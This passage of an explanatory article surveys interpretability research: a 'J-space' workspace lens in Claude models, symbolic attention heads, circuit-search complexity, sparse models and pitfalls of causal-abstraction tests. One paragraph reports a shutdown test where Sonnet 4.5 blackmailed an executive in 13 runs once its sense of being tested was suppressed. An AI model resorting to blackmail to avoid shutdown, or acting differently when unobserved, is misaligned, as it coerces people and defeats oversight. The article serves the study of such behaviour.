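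The researchers also removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. The most extensive version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but barely affected performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice exam questions. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model could write out its working.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that models use the J-space for flexible reasoning and not for automatic tasks. This is partly true by definition, because they suggest that one could call a task automatic if it doesn't need the J-space. The Spanish passages are better evidence, since all the tasks depended on the same fact and the theory predicted which answers would change.

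The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, and an audit that relies on it might entirely miss undesirable behaviour that the model has learned well. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

The lens can still reveal things that matter to an auditor. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 was given information that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The lens detected words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had identified the scenario as a test. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 after the researchers removed the directions for such words.

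#### What kind of structure this is

The workspace results reproduce several findings from Claude 3.5 Haiku with a different method. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens detected a planned rhyme at the start of a line, and exchanging "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". Exchanging the English words "big" and "long" changed an answer in Chinese to match. Intermediate concepts, planned rhymes and meanings shared between languages have now appeared in two generations of models. However, one company made both generations, and some researchers worked on both studies.

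Researchers can use the lens to find the concept "spider" and show that the answer depends on it, but the lens doesn't reveal which attention heads and layers produce that concept, or how the model gets from "spider" to eight legs. In the terms of causal abstraction, the study provides good evidence for some variables and much less for the rules that connect them.

### Can anyone else check?

Anthropic doesn't release the weights of its Claude models, so outsiders can't repeat these interventions. But it invited comments on the workspace study and published them together. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research but also point out important differences from the brain. For example,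 the J-space has no units of its own, because its directions run through the same units as everything else. They also suspect that the estimate of about 25 active concepts is too high, since several words may describe one idea.

Dehaene and Naccache wrote their comments while exchanging questions with one of the study's authors, which partly led to new analyses in the study, so their contribution is closer to peer review than to an independent test. In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. These checks support the method, but they can't confirm the numbers for Claude.

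Open-weight models allow fuller checks. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how models complete patterns such as "dax wug dax, lum pif lum, tor bek", where the next word should be "tor". They describe three groups of attention heads, and found them in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, replace each word with its role in the pattern, A or B.
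2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use the earlier examples to predict which role comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that has this role in the current example.

Yang and colleagues tested these functions by copying head outputs between prompts that followed different patterns, and reported similar heads in several other model families. Their account comes closer to a full algorithm than the workspace does, because it specifies rules as well as variables, but it covers a much narrower task.

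### How hard is the search?

Lindsey and colleagues report that when an attribution graph works, a trained researcher can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and get the overall picture in one to two hours. Checking that picture takes longer, and someone must first train the transcoder. Each graph also explains only one output, so analyzing 1,000 examples of a single task at this rate would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

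Automatic searches avoid this labour, but they cannot test every possible circuit. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and so about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets of heads. A clever search may not help. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the problem, such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, are intractable for multilayer perceptrons. This means that no method can solve every case in a reasonable time, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. Many versions remain intractable even when a researcher limits features such as the size of the circuit, or accepts an approximate answer.

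These results concern the worst case, which includes networks designed to be as confusing as possible. Training may produce networks that are much easier to search, as the success of attribution patching on the names task suggests. But the proofs mean that success on some tasks doesn't guarantee success on the next one.

An easier goal is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, a working circuit with at least one component that it can't lose. They prove that finding one is tractable. Suppose we start with an empty circuit and add the model's components one at a time until all of them are present. The empty circuit fails and the full one works, so at some point adding a single component must turn failure into success. We can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes at most 13 tests for Chinchilla's 5,120 heads. The resulting circuit may still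 contain thousands of components that do nothing, so it is far from an explanation.

### Paying for readability in training

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided part of the search by training weight-sparse transformers, which are simpler from the start. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The sparse models' circuits for simple programming tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted the next word equally well.

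One circuit closes quoted text in Python code with the matching kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output. A person can follow every step, including why the head attends to the opening mark, which an attribution graph would leave out.

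Making a model of a given size sparser makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Making the model larger can improve both, but Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability. No company is likely to use that much extra computation for a leading model. The approach also can't explain a model that already exists, unless researchers can reliably match its internals to those of a sparse one.

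### Is full reverse engineering still the aim?

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their goal was to reverse engineer how models work internally. They also reported that only an overwhelmingly large causal graph could describe the mechanisms faithfully, and they didn't expect cross-layer transcoders to be the best tool in the long run. The following month, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the more practical target of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. The workspace study fits that target better than the goal of reverse engineering them, because its method reads out some of what a model is processing without explaining the whole computation.

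Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved further away from full reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda and colleagues said they would focus on specific safety problems and judge methods by whether they helped with those problems. OpenAI's work on sparse models still aims at full reverse engineering, but for models built to be understood. These changes in strategy are only indirect evidence about what models contain. A team might give up on complete descriptions because none exist, or because finding them takes too much work.

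The research also takes long enough that its findings lag behind the newest models. Claude 3.5 Haiku was five months old when Anthropic published attribution graphs of it, and by October 2026 it was two years old. The workspace study narrowed the gap, since its main models date from the autumn of 2025 and the paper came out in July 2026, but Anthropic has since released more capable models. The lag is longest for the most detailed explanations. Researchers can read single concepts from fairly recent commercial models, but the step-by-step accounts concern older or smaller ones, and the circuits a person can follow completely come from models far too weak for practical use.

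## Can the methods report structure that is not there?

A person can check the quotation-mark circuit in a sparse model by reading it, but nobody can read a 70-billion-parameter model that way. Researchers instead search for structure and score what they find, and a search can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the model works. In a mild case of this, the Alpaca study's search found apparent structure in a network with random weights.

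That search could only rotate the activations. With more flexible maps, the problem gets much worse.

### Maps that do the computing themselves

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the alignment map may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the test is empty. For any network that performs a task and any algorithm that solves it, some map makes the two fit perfectly. The proof assumes that

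- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer
- in every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order
- the network solves the task.

These are fairly weak assumptions. The second almost always holds for transformers with random starting weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabulary.

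The three-number sum shows roughly why the theorem holds. Suppose a network adds b and c first, and a researcher claims that it adds a and b first. Each input produces a distinct activation vector, so a flexible enough map can work like a lookup table. It recovers the input (4, 5, 6) from its vector, computes 4 + 5, and puts 9 in the coordinate that stands for S. After the researcher swaps this 9 into the run on (1, 2, 3), the map has to turn the altered coordinates back into an activation vector. It can output any vector from which the remaining layers produce 12, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The prediction comes true even though the map, not the network, added a and b.

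Sutter and colleagues then tested whether ordinary training can find such maps. They compared maps that used plain neurons, rotations, and a reversible neural network of adjustable size. One test used the earlier matching task with two pairs of objects. With a rotation, the score for the "these two are equal" variables dropped substantially in the third layer, which seems to show where the computation happens. But with the reversible network, the score was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

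None of the maps got far above 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Further experiments suggested that the reversible network was too small, since the activations did seem to contain the object. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training may not find it.

For the names task, Sutter and colleagues used a simple algorithm with one variable, which records whether the sentence has the pattern "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". They looked for this variable in the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the reversible network fitted the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every step, including before training. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model can do the task. The two smallest models never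 learned it, and the reversible network fitted the algorithm to them better before training than after, so the quality of the fit can't be measuring what a model has learned.

The usual reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the score with a rotation rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as a good measure should. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear maps, but say they can't justify it formally. But the rotation's score sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the rotation may have done part of the task itself. There is also growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, which a search restricted to rotations could miss. If a more flexible map then succeeds, it may have found the variable in the network or computed it itself.

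Researchers had the same argument about classifiers that read information from activations, because a powerful classifier can learn the task itself instead of detecting information the network encodes. They proposed measuring how much a classifier could memorise, or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but never agreed on how simple a classifier has to be.

Testing on new inputs avoids some of this difficulty, because a lookup table has no entry for a name that wasn't in the training data. Sutter and colleagues' map worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when they used different names for training and testing, so the test has to change something that the map could have memorised. The left-boundary rotation in Alpaca passed a test of this kind, while the fit to random weights failed.

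### Several explanations with perfect scores

Even if a study uses only simple maps and its score holds up on new inputs, another explanation might score equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* investigates this with networks small enough that the researchers could list the candidate explanations and test each one.

Their main example is a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and return true if either holds. These algorithms have different intermediate variables, so they are different explanations of what happens inside the network. The researchers counted 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement.

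The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers first tested every possible part of the network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Often, more than one gate fits. For example, a neuron whose value is p + q gives 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. It computes "p or q" if we count both 1 and 2 as true, but "p and q" if we count only 2 as true. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total.

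The researchers got a similar result when they started with two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's variables. They found 159 ways to match variables to neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search, and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. The circuit figures are underestimates, because the researchers skipped circuits that used most of the network. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit search. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't reduce the list to one, and it is hard to see why an extra neuron should disqualify an otherwise good explanation.

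It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so a wrong explanation has fewer chances to fail than in a task with names or prices, which has thousands. Language models also use the same weights for a huge number of tasks, and when the researchers trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell. But the fall stopped being statistically significant after four gates, and a large model has far more places where an accidental match could occur. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that performed their part of the task perfectly. The researchers argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale has to show why.

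Some of these conflicts don't count against an abstract causal structure, because the same structure can be implemented in different places or by different circuits. The count includes the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, and searches in Pythia also found different circuits that carried out one mechanism. The perfect scores for two different algorithms are more worrying.

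Two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on others, so the choice between them matters to an auditor who wants to know what a model will do on inputs nobody has tried. One could argue that the choice doesn't matter if both always predict correctly, as Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics posit different underlying quantities but predict the same motion. To tell two explanations apart, we can look for a case where they predict different outputs, as the source (4, 7, 2) did for the sum. With only four inputs, there may be no such case left.

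### A pathway the model doesn't normally use

Swapping part of a vector can also create a variable that the model wasn't using. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when researchers swap activations along a single direction v:

h* = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

Here h is the activation on the base input and h′ is the activation on the source input. The formula replaces the amount of v in h with the amount in h′ and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

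Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when Mary's name comes first in the sentence and −1 when John's does, but it doesn't affect later layers. The second is 0 for every sentence, but changing it would affect later layers. Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of direction disconnected and the second dormant. Swapping either coordinate between sentences has no effect, because later layers don't use the first and the second is always 0.

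Now swap along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, with h = (−1, 0) and h′ = (1, 0). The difference v·h′ − v·h is √2, so

h* = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The dormant coordinate is now 1, a value no real sentence produces, and the later layers respond to it. If they respond by changing the name, the diagonal appears to store the order of the names. A search for directions that have the predicted effect would then choose the diagonal.

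MLP layers have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but adds a vector of only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activity are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the position signal in the names circuit. They searched the MLP in layer 8, which has no significant role in that circuit, and also the residual stream just after it, where the signal passes from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. The table shows how much of the logit difference each swap removed and how often the model then chose the other name, as predicted. Above 100%, the model prefers the other name on average:

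| What they swapped | Logit difference removed | Other name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

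In the residual stream, all three swaps worked. In the MLP, swapping one direction removed nearly half of the logit difference, while swapping the whole activation removed none. Most of the direction's effect depended on a part of it that doesn't affect later layers on its own. Makelov and colleagues tested these directions on sentences with new names, objects and templates, so testing on new inputs doesn't expose this problem, although it did expose the lookup-table maps. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

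They expect such directions to be common. If one component sends a signal to another through the residual stream, any MLP layer in between receives the signal too, and some pattern of its neurons can write in the direction the second component reads. They found similar cases in GPT-2 XL, where a swap could change the city the model gave for the Eiffel Tower.

#### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They repeated the names experiment and got similar results: the model gave the predicted name in about 70% of cases for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP. In their view, 4% means that the search found nothing in the MLP, so nobody should have been misled. They also object to measuring success by the logit difference,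 because it can shrink by about half without changing the model's choice, as when the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%.

This is a fair objection to calling the MLP direction a discovered variable. But models often spread a signal over several components, and Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with an effect of this size could together reverse the answer. A strict threshold would reject the false direction here, but it might also reject a real one that carries only part of a signal.

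The evidence from factual recall is weaker. Wu and colleagues note that each direction in that experiment came from a single pair of facts and was tested on the same pair. Such a direction fits a trivial algorithm that returns the source's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

Their most technical objection concerns a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an illustration. It turns an input x into three hidden units, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit clearly carries the signal, since replacing its value for a base input of 1 with its value for a source input of 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. But part of this direction is disconnected, because raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When Wu and colleagues removed that part and repeated the swap, the output rose only to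 1.8, so a check meant to catch false directions seems to reject a real one.

The figure of 1.8 comes from using a shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction using a vector of length 1, which makes the hidden units 1, 1.6 and 1.8 and the output 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The third unit therefore passes the check, but so does the false direction. The output depends on only one direction in this network, and both directions reduce to it once the disconnected part is removed. The toy example therefore doesn't settle the dispute. The check is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, whose output depends on hundreds of directions.

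A more charitable reading of the MLP result is that the layer contains two signals about name order that normally cancel each other out, and the swap changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but consider it unlikely, because their argument predicts such a pair in every MLP layer along the path, whatever its weights. That seems right, since a pattern that appears even with random weights is weak evidence of what the layer learned in training.

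The risk is greater when a search chooses a few directions from a large space, especially inside an MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream, which carries everything that passes between layers at a token. Many of the binding experiments replaced the whole residual stream vector at a word, so they couldn't combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one within that vector.

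### What each kind of evidence permits

Studies can also find something real and then describe it too strongly. Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show what each rung of the causal ladder allows a researcher to claim:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier predicts from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse | Refusal is readable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
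| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will stop new jailbreaks |
| On one prompt that got past the model's safeguards, a particular change would have led to a refusal | The change would have worked in that run | The change would work on other prompts |

They recommend that researchers also state which hypotheses their experiments can't tell apart. They call this set an equivalence class. Evidence can show that the correct hypothesis is in the set without showing which one it is. On this view, the XOR experiments did produce a result, a very large set of explanations, and it would be a mistake to publish one of them as the answer.

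The size of the set depends on the experiments available. For example, if every text that changes in sentiment also changes in topic, no analysis of those texts can find a separate variable for sentiment.

### Choosing the variables

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an online post, turns this last problem into an argument against causal abstraction. It describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which causes the output. A simpler model attributes the output to the other, irrelevant input. The simpler model passes the formal test for a causal abstraction as long as the inputs stay equal, but it makes a wrong prediction when they differ. It passes only because its variables are limited to too narrow a range of values.

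Something similar could easily happen in a language model. Suppose every test prompt asks about the person mentioned first. A variable defined as "the person in the question" would then get the same score from the same swaps as one defined as "the first person mentioned". Prompts that ask about the second person would distinguish the two definitions.

One reader replied to the post that the explanation should state the condition under which it holds, that the two inputs are equal. Explanations that hold only for typical inputs can still be useful, and no finite test can rule out that a model will behave differently on the next input. The post's author agreed that adding the condition would make the predictions correct, but argued that the explanation would still give the wrong cause. Stating the condition may be enough for a researcher who wants to predict ordinary behaviour, but it isn't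 enough for one who wants to know how the model works.

Researchers can't use a score to make this choice, because they have to choose the variables and their possible values before there is anything to score. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* notes that there is no systematic method for deciding which algorithms to test, and that earlier studies proposed a few by hand. Researchers also proposed the four candidates for Alpaca's price task by hand.

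Researchers also have to decide which parts of the network count as units. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their verdict on the MLP depends on treating MLP layers and attention heads as separate. Rotating the coordinates of their toy network makes the false direction the one that carries the signal. They defend the usual boundaries because the two kinds of component have repeatedly turned out to do different jobs. This is a reasonable judgement, but a swap cannot prove it.

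Linguistic theory can make the choice less arbitrary, because linguists proposed fillers and gaps to explain human languages long before anyone searched for them in a transformer. The theory also predicts which sentences should share a variable. If a direction learned from questions such as "What did Mary buy?" works in relative clauses and fails in sentences without a gap, it has passed a test that nobody designed to suit the model. A lookup table would not be expected to follow that pattern. But a theory of human language supplies only candidate variables, and a model may analyse sentences in ways that linguists have no term for.

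### Checks for a claimed structure

Before accepting that a study has found an abstract causal structure, a reader should be able to confirm that the researchers

- stated the variables, their possible values and the intended inputs before the search, and varied separately anything that usually changes together
- ran the same search, with an equally flexible map, on a network with random weights and got a much lower score
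- tested the result on names, wording and answer formats that the search hadn't used
- compared it with rival algorithms on inputs where the rivals predict different answers
- counted how often the model gave the predicted answer, as well as how far the logits moved
- swapped the whole component too, and checked that the effect of a chosen direction survives without its disconnected part
- repeated the search on new samples and reported every explanation that passed
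- limited their conclusion to the interventions and kinds of input they had tested.
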